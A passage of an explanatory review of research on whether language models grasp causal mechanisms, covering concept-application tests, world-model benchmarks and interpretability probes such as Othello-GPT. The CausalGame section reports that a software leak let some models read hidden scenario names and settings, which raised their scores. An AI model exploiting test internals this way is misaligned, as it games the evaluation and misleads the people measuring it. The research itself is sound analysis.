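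A person can work this out by applying the rule to each pair of neighbouring gears, without picturing them turning. Mechanistic knowledge therefore doesn't require mental simulation, and a model that cannot simulate might still reason its way to the answer. A wrong answer about an image doesn't show that the model's reasoning failed, because it may have misjudged which gears touch. The lack of improvement with size is also weak evidence of a permanent limit, since all the models came from the same period and later ones differ in training as well as size.

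### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between explaining a concept and applying it more generally. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete an ABAB poem, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly says that it doesn't.

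The argument starts from how exams work. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and write faulty haiku, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

Let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a correct statement or example of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be the learner's judgement of x. A learner fully understands the concept if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x. A *keystone* is a smallest set of x's such that any person who judges all of them correctly fully understands the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it judges the whole keystone correctly but f(x) differs from f\*(x) for some other x. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

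Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases, and 94 percent of the definitions were correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then tested whether it could recognize examples, produce its own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Critics have objected to how the researchers calculated the first figure. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make random guessing equal 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28 percent of the examples, not 55 percent. Doubling the rate helps show how far a model is from guessing, but it makes the figure easy to misread. The rates for the other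 two tasks weren't doubled, so the models failed those 40 percent of the time.

A bigger problem is that no people took the same test. The definition of a keystone assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also apply it, but students often memorize definitions they can't use. Some of the answer keys are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can reasonably disagree about such posts. Without human scores, it is hard to tell how much of the 28 percent is peculiar to language models.

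### Inconsistent or consistently wrong?

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or conflicting ideas. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a pair of words that do or don't almost rhyme, and later judged in a separate query whether it was an example. The researchers doubled these figures too. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 6.5 percent. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the figure was 2 percent or less.

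The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. This fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but still failed 39 percent of the time when producing examples and 52 percent when editing them. DeepSeek-V3 failed 38 and 36 percent of the time on the same tasks. Training a model to reason step by step may therefore make its judgements more consistent without making it better at applying a definition.

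In a further test without human graders, each time a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one in 31 percent of cases, which Mancoridis and colleagues doubled and reported as 0.62. They call this figure a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in answering and in grading. But some disagreements may have other causes, such as an ambiguous question or a "slightly wrong" answer that was acceptable.

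The models in the study could not always apply a concept they had defined correctly. None of the 32 concepts was a machine, so the study does not show how well these models would use an explanation of a zip or a bicycle.

### Success for the wrong reason

Engineers often ask a model to improve a system and explain why the change should help. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested these abilities separately on two technical tasks, with case studies of Claude Opus 4.5.

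One task was to make programs run faster by adding any of 12 types of hint for the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. The model received measurements such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, but these reveal only a little of what happens inside a processor. The other task was to choose settings for training a neural network, such as how large a step to take at each update. The information the model received in this task showed directly whether the network's errors were shrinking and training was stable.

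At each step, the model gave its reasoning and made a change. Chacón Sartori recorded whether the change improved the result and whether the measurements agreed with the explanation.

| | Change improved the result | Measurements agreed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

If 72 percent of the changes to programs worked but only 41 percent of the explanations held up, then at least 31 percent of the changes worked even though their explanations failed. For one program, the model proposed a change to reduce failed look-ups in fast memory. The program became up to 1.3 percent faster, but the proportion of failed look-ups stayed at about 22.2 percent, so something else must have caused any improvement.

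At least 30 percent of the changes to the training settings failed even though the model's explanation was correct. In one case, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a switch in training method. It then limited the size of the updates, but the network's error on test examples rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. If the measurements reveal little, the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training text. These rules often work, but the reasons that come with them may not apply to the program at hand. If the measurements reveal a lot, the model can diagnose the problem but may still not know which remedy will work. Chacón Sartori presents this only as a candidate explanation because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of options.

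The two cases also suggest that some explanations were harder to get right than others. The explanation about fast memory predicted what the model's own change would do, while the one about unstable training described something that had already happened and was visible in the measurements. A model will score higher on the second kind, so part of the gap between 41 and 90 percent may come from the type of claim. Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages for explanations could also be off by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can change by coincidence.

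It would also help to know how often a randomly chosen hint speeds up a program. If most hints do, a success rate of 72 percent requires little skill. A gain of 1.3 percent could be ordinary variation between runs.

Even so, the result about compiler hints matters to anyone who relies on a model's explanations, because correct and incorrect explanations were equally well organized and a reader could not have told which to trust. Chacón Sartori compares this to *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did, and notes that healthy people do this too. A mechanic can likewise make repairs that work and be wrong about why they work. A mistaken explanation becomes a problem when conditions change, because the rule of thumb may stop working and someone relying on the explanation would have no warning.

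### Testing a model against its own explanation

Researchers could adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to language models by having a model rate its understanding of a device, explain the device, answer questions and rate its understanding again. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, studied people's understanding of a chatbot instead. They asked 80 students to explain how ChatGPT works, and the students then gave lower ratings to their own understanding of it.

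The request for an explanation could stay much the same. Elsayed and Verheyen adapted the original and told participants to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". The questions would need to change more, because models have probably read the answers to the usual ones. The researcher should ask about devices with an altered part, and compare each answer with both the model's own explanation and the truth.

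For example, a model might explain that the pedals of a bicycle turn a toothed wheel, which pulls a chain, which turns a smaller toothed wheel attached to the back wheel. The researcher then asks what would happen if the chain crossed over itself in a figure of eight. According to this explanation, the back wheel would turn backwards. On most bicycles, though, the hub of the back wheel contains a freewheel, which lets the rider stop pedalling while the wheel keeps turning. A crossed chain would only spin the freewheel, and the bicycle would stay where it was. There are four possible results:

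| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows from the explanation** | The model included the freewheel and used it | The model left out the freewheel and reasoned correctly from what remained |
| **Doesn't follow from it** | The model left out the freewheel but took account of it in its answer | The model included the freewheel but ignored it in its answer |

The two results in the right-hand column are different failures, though a score that counts only right answers would not distinguish them. In one, the model reasons correctly from an incomplete explanation, so it is using a causal model, as a person with a mistaken idea of a bicycle might. In the other, the model ignores its own correct explanation, like a student who can recite how a barometer works but can't say what piercing the capsule would do.

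Someone has to decide what follows from an explanation without relying on their own knowledge of bicycles. The researcher could replace the names of the parts with invented words and have a second person work out the answer from the explanation alone. Some questions should be about changes that make no difference, such as a longer bell or an extra pulley that only redirects the rope. Otherwise, a model could do well by assuming that every change matters.

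Even when a model's right answer follows from the explanation, the model may have remembered the answer. To test this, a researcher could give the model an explanation of an unusual design, such as a bicycle whose pedals drive the front wheel, and ask what happens if the chain breaks or the back wheel jams. The model will answer for the unusual design if it uses the explanation, but will tend to answer for an ordinary bicycle if it relies on memory.

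The ratings would be the hardest part to interpret. A model may lower its rating because it has read about the illusion of explanatory depth, or because it tends to back down when questioned, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when users disputed its correct answers about causes. The researcher should therefore also collect ratings for facts and procedures, and check whether the model's rating for each device predicts how many questions about altered parts it answers correctly.

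## Can models learn an unfamiliar system and reuse what they learned?

A model can answer questions about bicycles using what people have written about them. To rule this out, researchers build systems that no text describes, let models study them, and then ask about situations the models haven't seen. Success can take up to three steps. A model has to *explore* by choosing actions that reveal how the system works, *represent* what it finds (for example, as a set of rules or a causal diagram), and *compute* the answer to a new question from that representation. The blicket detector involves the same steps, but there is much less to learn about each machine.

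### Learning a small world by playing with it

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general method called WorldTest and applies it in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds. Each world is a grid of coloured cells with its own hidden rules. Some resemble board games, and others imitate plant growth or sandcastle building. The player explores by pressing arrow keys, clicking on cells, waiting or resetting the world, and can't win points while exploring. The player knows what kind of question will follow, but not the question itself.

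One world hides treasure in a grid of five by five cells. The arrow keys move a grey probe, a bar at the top gives a rough distance to the nearest treasure, and clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold. In this world, the three kinds of question could look like this:

- *Filling in a hidden part.* The player watches a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end, and picks the missing part from six options. If the probe was at the top of a masked column and someone pressed "down" three times, it should now be three cells lower.
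- *Detecting a change.* One rule changes while the player is acting, and the player has to say when. For example, the left key might start moving the probe to the right.
- *Planning.* The player has to bring part of the grid into a given state, such as having the probe in the bottom right corner, and can no longer reset the world.

Each world has one question of each kind, for a total of 129 tasks. A player who has learned only to predict the next frame may fail at planning, so the mix of questions tests whether a player can use the same knowledge for several purposes. Warrier and colleagues call such knowledge a *world model*, an internal representation of a system's states and how they change.

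They tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Hidden part | Change | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (combined score) | | | | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | | 39.9% | |

None of the original five models beat random play at planning, although random play had up to 1,000 moves per problem.

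The human lead is real but smaller than it looks in the table. About 20 people tried each problem, and the combined human score uses the 80th percentile of their results, so a planning problem gets full marks even if only a quarter of them solve it. Each model had one attempt. People also saw a moving picture, while models read the grid as lists of colour names. On 24 of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 6 and 26 percent depending on the wording of the prompt, though no prompt brought any model close to the human score.

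### Did the models explore badly?

People used resets as an experimental tool. After a reset, they tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to change one thing and keep the rest the same. On a scale where 1 means the sequences of actions before and after the reset were identical, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

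The models also rarely waited to see what would happen. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4 pressed the right key, saw a blue cell move left, and concluded that the keys worked in reverse. During the test, it watched the cell move while nobody pressed anything. It never mentioned waiting in its notes from the exploration phase. Waiting is the control condition in such a world, because without it a player can't distinguish a key's effect from what would have happened anyway.

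Poor exploration doesn't explain the whole gap. Warrier and colleagues measured the share of each world's rules that came into play at least once during exploration. It averaged 92.5 percent for people and between 69 and 83 percent for the models. Models that had seen most of the rules at work still failed most of the tasks, so they must often have drawn the wrong conclusions or failed to use the right ones. In some cases, a model noticed during the test that the world contradicted a rule it had inferred, but still answered according to the rule.

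Having the right rules isn't enough either. Warrier and colleagues wrote a program that could run each world's actual code, and it still did worse than the combined human player on all three kinds of task. They describe its scores on two of the tasks as an upper limit for methods that predict the next state, but the program used the code crudely. For instance, to detect a change, it ran the old and new versions with random actions and reported the first difference, which may be a coincidence if the world is partly random.

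### Writing the rules down

Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has worked out the causes. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a property of an imaginary crystal from records of other crystals that obey the same hidden causal model. Given only observations of six-variable systems, GPT-5.2 solved 92 percent of the tasks, but its causal diagrams had an F1 score of 0.47.

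Batzoglou (2026), in *ReplaySCM*, therefore asks for the causal model itself, in a form that a program can run. All variables are either 0 or 1. The smallest example has two of them, R and Y, and two records:

1. Nobody intervenes. R is 0 and Y is 1.
2. Someone sets R to 1. Y is then 0.

The rule "Y = not R" reproduces both records, and "Y = R" reproduces neither. The real problems have six to ten variables, three of which have no causes within the system. The model reads tables of results, most of them from interventions, and writes a rule for each remaining variable. A program then runs these rules under eight sets of conditions the model hasn't seen. Rules that give the right results get full credit, however the model phrases them. As in Corr2Cause, the variables have meaningless names.

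In one version, the model learns the causal order of the variables, meaning that each variable can depend only on earlier ones. In another, it has to work out the order. The table shows how often the rules reproduced all the evidence, and how often they also gave the right result in every new case:

| | Order given: fits evidence | Order given: also right on new cases | Order hidden: fits evidence | Order hidden: also right on new cases |
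|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| Search program | 99.6% | 60% | 99.6% | 62% |

Hiding the order hurt most models badly, but GPT-5.4 only a little. One of GPT-5.4's errors shows why the order helps. It wrote a correct rule for the variable X2 when it was given the order, but when the order was hidden, it made X2 depend on X1, which comes later and therefore can't be a cause of X2. The rule looked plausible because the two often matched in the evidence, but this was only a correlation, so the rule gave the wrong value for X2 when a new intervention set X1 from outside.

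When GPT-5.4 also had to identify which variables had no causes in the system, it fitted the evidence in 8 of 100 problems and got all the new cases right in 2.

### When several models fit the same evidence

The search program fitted nearly all the evidence but still failed on new cases in about two out of five problems, because a limited set of experiments often fits more than one rule.

In one problem, the true rule made X5 equal to 1 if the following two statements were both true or both false:

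- X3 and X6 are both 1.
- At least one of X4 and X7 is 1.

GPT-5.4 wrote a different rule that agreed with every record. The two rules disagree in only 3 of the 16 combinations of X3, X4, X6 and X7, and none of those 3 appeared in the evidence about X5. A new intervention then produced a case where all four variables were 0. Both statements are false in that case, so X5 should be 1, but GPT-5.4's rule gave 0.

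Calling this a failure of causal reasoning would be unfair, since GPT-5.4's rule fit all the evidence. Choosing the shortest rule that fits doesn't reliably find the true one. In another problem, GPT-5.4 fitted the evidence with "X6 or X7", but the true rule was longer and involved X1, X4 and X7.

Batzoglou dealt with this by adding experiments until they ruled out every rival model that the language models and search programs had found. In this version, every language model's answer that fitted the evidence was also right in all the new cases. The language models still did worse when the order was hidden. The remaining difficulty was finding any set of rules that fitted the evidence.

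### Building a model or using one?

To separate these two abilities, Batzoglou also gave the models a set of rules that already fitted the evidence. The models had to change the rules so that the new set still fitted the evidence but behaved differently in some other case, and then name an intervention that would reveal the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95 percent of the problems with hidden order, but solved only 11 percent of the corresponding problems from scratch. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 84 percent, compared with 62 percent from scratch.

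These models can evidently compute the results of interventions from a causal model they are given. The comparison is a little generous, because changing one rule in a working set is much easier than writing all of them, but it fits the other results. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 found exactly the right direct causes for 74 percent of variables, but it did so for every variable in only 28 percent of problems. If each of five variables had an independent 74 percent chance of being right, all five would be right only 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). When GPT-5.4 got all the direct causes right, its rules fitted the evidence 96 percent of the time.

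The low scores therefore come mainly from the models' difficulty representing the system, and partly from grading that gives no credit for four correct rules out of five. The models also had to do the whole search without tools, and few people could do that in their heads.

### Data, a story and the option to decline

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) lets language models write and run code. Each of its 953 scenes has a hidden causal model, a table of data generated from it, and a story that describes the causal links. The language model has to extract the causal diagram from the story, decide whether the data can answer the question, and if so, calculate the answer. It doesn't choose any experiments.

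In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both whether the farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose, but the table leaves it out. Adjusting for the recorded variables cannot separate the effect of irrigation from that of the soil. Some questions cannot be answered without further assumptions, and the right response is to decline to answer them.

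The results include newer models than this section's other tests. Each model took a 100-task exam three times. "Pass rate" covers the tasks with a single right response, including those where the model should decline. The other columns measure errors in numerical answers, so lower is better, and the last one also penalizes bad estimates of uncertainty.

| | Pass rate | Typical error | Combined numerical score |
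|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 | 0.507 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.186 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 | 1.308 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 | 0.454 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.103 | 0.501 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 0.099 | 0.464 |

Claude Fable 5.1's figures are hard to interpret because its provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers.

GPT-6 Astra's lead comes entirely from the pass rate, which combines the ability to work out effects with the ability to decline questions that have no answer. If 17 questions have an answer and 17 don't, a model that correctly answers 15 of the answerable questions and declines 5 of the others passes 59 percent. A model that also answers 15 correctly but declines 16 passes 91 percent, though it is no better at working out effects. The pass rate alone doesn't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from declining more of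 the unanswerable questions.

The scoring rules out the possibility that GPT-6 Astra simply declined many questions. If a model declines a numerical question that has an answer, the question moves into the pass-rate group and counts as a failure. This group stayed at its minimum of 34 questions in all three exams for GPT-6 Astra, but grew to as many as 38 for Qwen 3.6.

Numerical answers are a better test of whether models have improved at calculating effects. GPT-6 Astra improved here too, with a typical error well under half of GPT-5.5's. But it was no more accurate than GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that passed far fewer of the other tasks. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GLM 5.3 is therefore more likely to come from its judgement about diagrams and about which questions have answers. This judgement is also causal reasoning, since someone who doesn't see that the missing soil variable matters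 has no reason to decline to answer. The exam also includes ordinary prediction, so the numerical results are weaker evidence about causal reasoning than they appear.

### Drones that don't come back

In *CausalDS*, the story describes the hidden causes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, left them for the models to discover. The player designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine and the antenna. It can test designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits a final design, which flies on 1,000 drones, and a short report explaining it. The 14 scenarios involve three standard obstacles to causal inference:

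- *Selection bias* means that the data leave out some cases for a reason connected with the outcome. Here, the records from before the game cover only drones that survived.
- *Measurement error* makes the recorded values differ from the true ones.
- A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded common cause.

In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose storms break the antennas of 100 drones out of 200, and 80 of these survive, compared with 40 of the 100 whose antennas still work. Two-thirds of the 120 survivors have broken antennas, so someone who sees only the survivors may conclude that the antenna needs more protection. But if protection kept every antenna working, only about 80 of the 200 drones would survive instead of 120.

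In the game's other main trap, low-flying drones fail more often because of electromagnetic interference, which the initial data don't show. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university behind the study, compares this to William Farr's conclusion in the 1850s that living on higher ground protected Londoners from cholera, when the cause was contaminated water in low-lying areas.

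None of the 30 models won on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a survival rate of 68.0 percent, and the others scored between 59 and 68 percent. Winning required 75 percent in most comparisons, and the best possible designs scored 78 to 85 percent. The original design, submitted unchanged, scored 49 percent.

The best possible designs are a harsh standard, because Chen and colleagues calculated them from the hidden causal model. If a player spreads 200 drones over ten batches of 20, a design with a true survival rate of 70 percent will usually show a rate between 50 and 90 percent, so it is hard to recognize a design that is 8 points better. It would be fairer to compare players with an ideal experimenter who has the same 200 drones.

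Still, small batches don't explain all of the failures. In about 10 percent of the antenna sessions, the model tried a suitably low level of antenna protection and then submitted a design with a much higher one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this after a low level had given it a survival rate of 70 percent. These models had run the right experiment but hadn't understood the result. Chen and colleagues also criticize models for hardly varying some parts in three-quarters of these sessions. That is less clearly a fault, since a player with seven parts and only ten batches has to keep some parts fixed.

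Forming a new representation of the system seems to be the main difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection bias from the data, survival rose from 63.8 to 72.5 percent for models that ran their own experiments, and from 65.4 to 72.6 percent for models that only analysed the data they received. Checking for the bias is not hard. In Chen and colleagues' example, flying a new batch of the original design gives a survival rate of 40 percent, compared with 100 percent in the old records, which contain only survivors.

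The written reports support the same conclusion, since only 5 to 7 percent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The three language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on this part, and a short report may leave out things the player knew. But the grades did predict final test results among designs that had done well in exploration, with survival rates of 75 to 85 percent. Those with full credit for causal reasoning did 3 points better in the final test, and the others did 4.5 points worse.

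### Do tools and code close the gap?

Code helps models most with computation. The search program in ReplaySCM fitted almost all the evidence, and a language model that could write and run such a program might do so too, though Batzoglou didn't allow this. Like the search program, the model would then need more experiments to choose between the rules that fit.

Code helped less in the drone game. Five models averaged 67.4 percent when they worked through OpenCode, a program for coding agents, and 60.5 percent with a simpler set-up. The gain was substantial but not enough to win. More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8 percent at its normal reasoning setting, 67.8 at a higher one and 65.4 at the highest. An analysis program can compare survival rates precisely, but someone still has to suspect that the records leave out the lost drones.

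A software leak during the study suggests that models do better when they know what to suspect. The leak let some models find the scenario's internal name, such as one containing the words "deployment zone trap". Survival in the affected runs was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues closed the leak. Some of the models could also read other hidden settings, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

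Models can also gain from checking their own conclusions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the models' stopping too early was a major weakness in the crystal experiments. On the project's website, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, they report that adding a step in which the model checks its theory against the evidence it has collected raised accuracy from 48 to 60 percent in systems of four variables.

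## Is there causal structure inside the network?

A language model's answers can't settle whether it uses a causal model or many rules of thumb. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems to converse intelligently but looks up every reply in an enormous table. No real network could store that much, but thousands of narrow rules might have a similar effect. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore study what happens inside networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn against replacing behavioural tests with this work, because a model's errors help to show which mechanism it uses.

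### What a probe can show

As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. To build a probe for rain, for example, they run the network on many stories, label each as rainy or dry, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged. They then test the probe on new stories.

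The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A positive score means "rain". A linear probe does very little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the network must already hold the information in a simple form. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network. It can find more complicated patterns, but it may also do some of the work that researchers want to credit to the network they are studying. A useful check is to train the same probe on a network with random settings.

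Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the information affects the output.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In an *interchange intervention*, they copy activations from one input to another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of activations holds the sum of the first two. The test has four steps:

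1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4 + 7 + 5 and record the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal, 11.
3. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the new answer with the predicted one, 11 + 3 = 14.

An answer of 14 supports the hypothesis. The answer will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the activations hold only the first number, and the answer will still be 6 if the network doesn't use the activations. The swap is an intervention in Pearl's sense, carried out on the network itself.

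A causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the model's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network's activations. The effects rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the causal model and the network behave alike.

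*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the method to BERT, an early language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers compared BERT with a causal model that works out how the parts of the two sentences are related and then combines the results. They tried swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples. For almost every variable in the causal model, they found a sizeable set of examples on which BERT behaved as the model predicted, but it did not fit all of them. BERT may therefore have used the logical structure for some examples and something else for others.

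The method can also find structure that isn't there. A variable's value is usually spread over many activations, so researchers need a function, called an alignment map, to translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex.

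Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a sufficiently complicated map, they reached 100 percent accuracy on language models with random settings, which cannot do the task at all, so the accuracy came from the map. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but some networks may store information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. They see no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be. However, they found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so reporting how complicated a map was needed is informative.

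### A network that learned Othello

The best-known use of these methods is on Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

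The main version of Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data did not include the board or the rules. In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

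The researchers then trained non-linear probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The best probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network.

Next they edited the board inside the network. Suppose D4 is black, E4 is white, F4 is empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play F4 because this traps the white disc on E4. If E4 were black, F4 would no longer trap anything in that row. Li and colleagues made such changes by adjusting the activations until the probe gave the new colour, without changing the list of moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

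Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later repeated the experiment with a simpler type of edit. The table shows the average number of errors per board:

| | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: one disc changed, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: one disc changed, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
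| Nanda: one disc changed | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: one disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results for the unreachable boards are the most informative, because no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards and so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them. Its predictions still matched the moves that would be legal on them, which is good evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

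Nanda and colleagues also showed that this representation is simpler than it first appeared. Earlier linear probes for "black" and "white" were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. But the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6 percent of the time. The researchers could edit a square just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. The problem that Sutter and colleagues identified is unlikely to arise with such simple tools.

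### Many local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it works out the board from the list of moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that it uses many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than a general procedure for turning over trapped discs. One rule applies when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

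The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. In three of its eight layers, the researchers found individual neurons that detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal, almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is a useful shortcut because edge squares are rarely legal early in a game. Nanda and colleagues had already found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. Editing its internal board still changed its moves, so it was probably using both the board and some shortcuts.

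The report's best guess is that Othello-GPT learned only "a bag of independent heuristics", though its evidence doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm as well. The earlier result still holds, because the network can represent and use the board even if it works it out piecemeal. But the finding matters for the criterion that causal knowledge should let someone change one mechanism and keep the rest. If diagonal lines no longer counted, a person would drop one clause from the rule for legal moves, while Othello-GPT would need changes to separate pattern detectors across the whole board.

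The local rules may also be the best this kind of network can do. A person updates the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't make sixty such updates in a row.

### When a model encodes a cause but doesn't report it

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used probes to study how ordinary language models handle causal questions. They tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. All nine models are open, and none is newer than 2024. For their main questions, they chose 80 from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no causal questions by Jin and colleagues. The stories in these 80 questions contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

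A linear probe trained on questions that agree with common sense, then used unchanged on these 80, recovered the answer the story supports in about 97 percent of cases or more on every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 percent of the time. Larger models did no better than chance either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen was right half the time, while its probe was right every time.

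The probe might have been responding to particular words, so Ding and Zhang tried several controls:

- They trained similar probes on random labels. These probes averaged between 64 and 69 percent, so the flexibility of the probe explains only part of its success.
- They removed words such as "causes" from 20 stories that described a direct cause. The probe still accepted all of them. When they added a causal claim to stories whose evidence contradicted it, the probe rejected all of them.
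- They wrote six types of question, with 24 of each, to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. Two types described the same observations and differed only in what happened under an intervention. The probe was right on every question in both models they tested.

These controls make it unlikely that the probe simply reacts to causal words. But the models also answered the six types of question correctly, so the best-controlled questions show no gap between what a model encodes and what it answers. The gap comes from the CLadder questions, where Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly overlap with the format of the question. The probe also depended on wording, averaging only 67 percent on other phrasings of the CLadder questions after being trained on one.

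It is also uncertain whether the models use the information the probe detects. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the researchers identified the main direction in which activations differ between a question and its reverse ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"). Removing this direction eliminated 96 percent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, a large drop was to be expected, because the researchers had calculated the direction from such pairs. Setting the activations to a different value along this direction barely changed the model's answers.

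They then took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and replaced its activations with those from similar questions it had got right. This corrected 57 percent of the answers, compared with 31 percent when the activations came from random questions. But they made the swap in the network's last block, where the new activations determine the answer almost entirely, so the model may have given the other question's answer, which would often happen to be correct.

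The same Qwen model's accuracy changed with the format of the question, from 26 percent when asked whether C caused E to 99 percent when it had to choose between C → E and E → C. The two tasks aren't equivalent, since the second assumes that one causes the other. Still, the result fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could draw a story's causal diagram and then give an answer that contradicted it.

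### Understanding through a mixture of mechanisms

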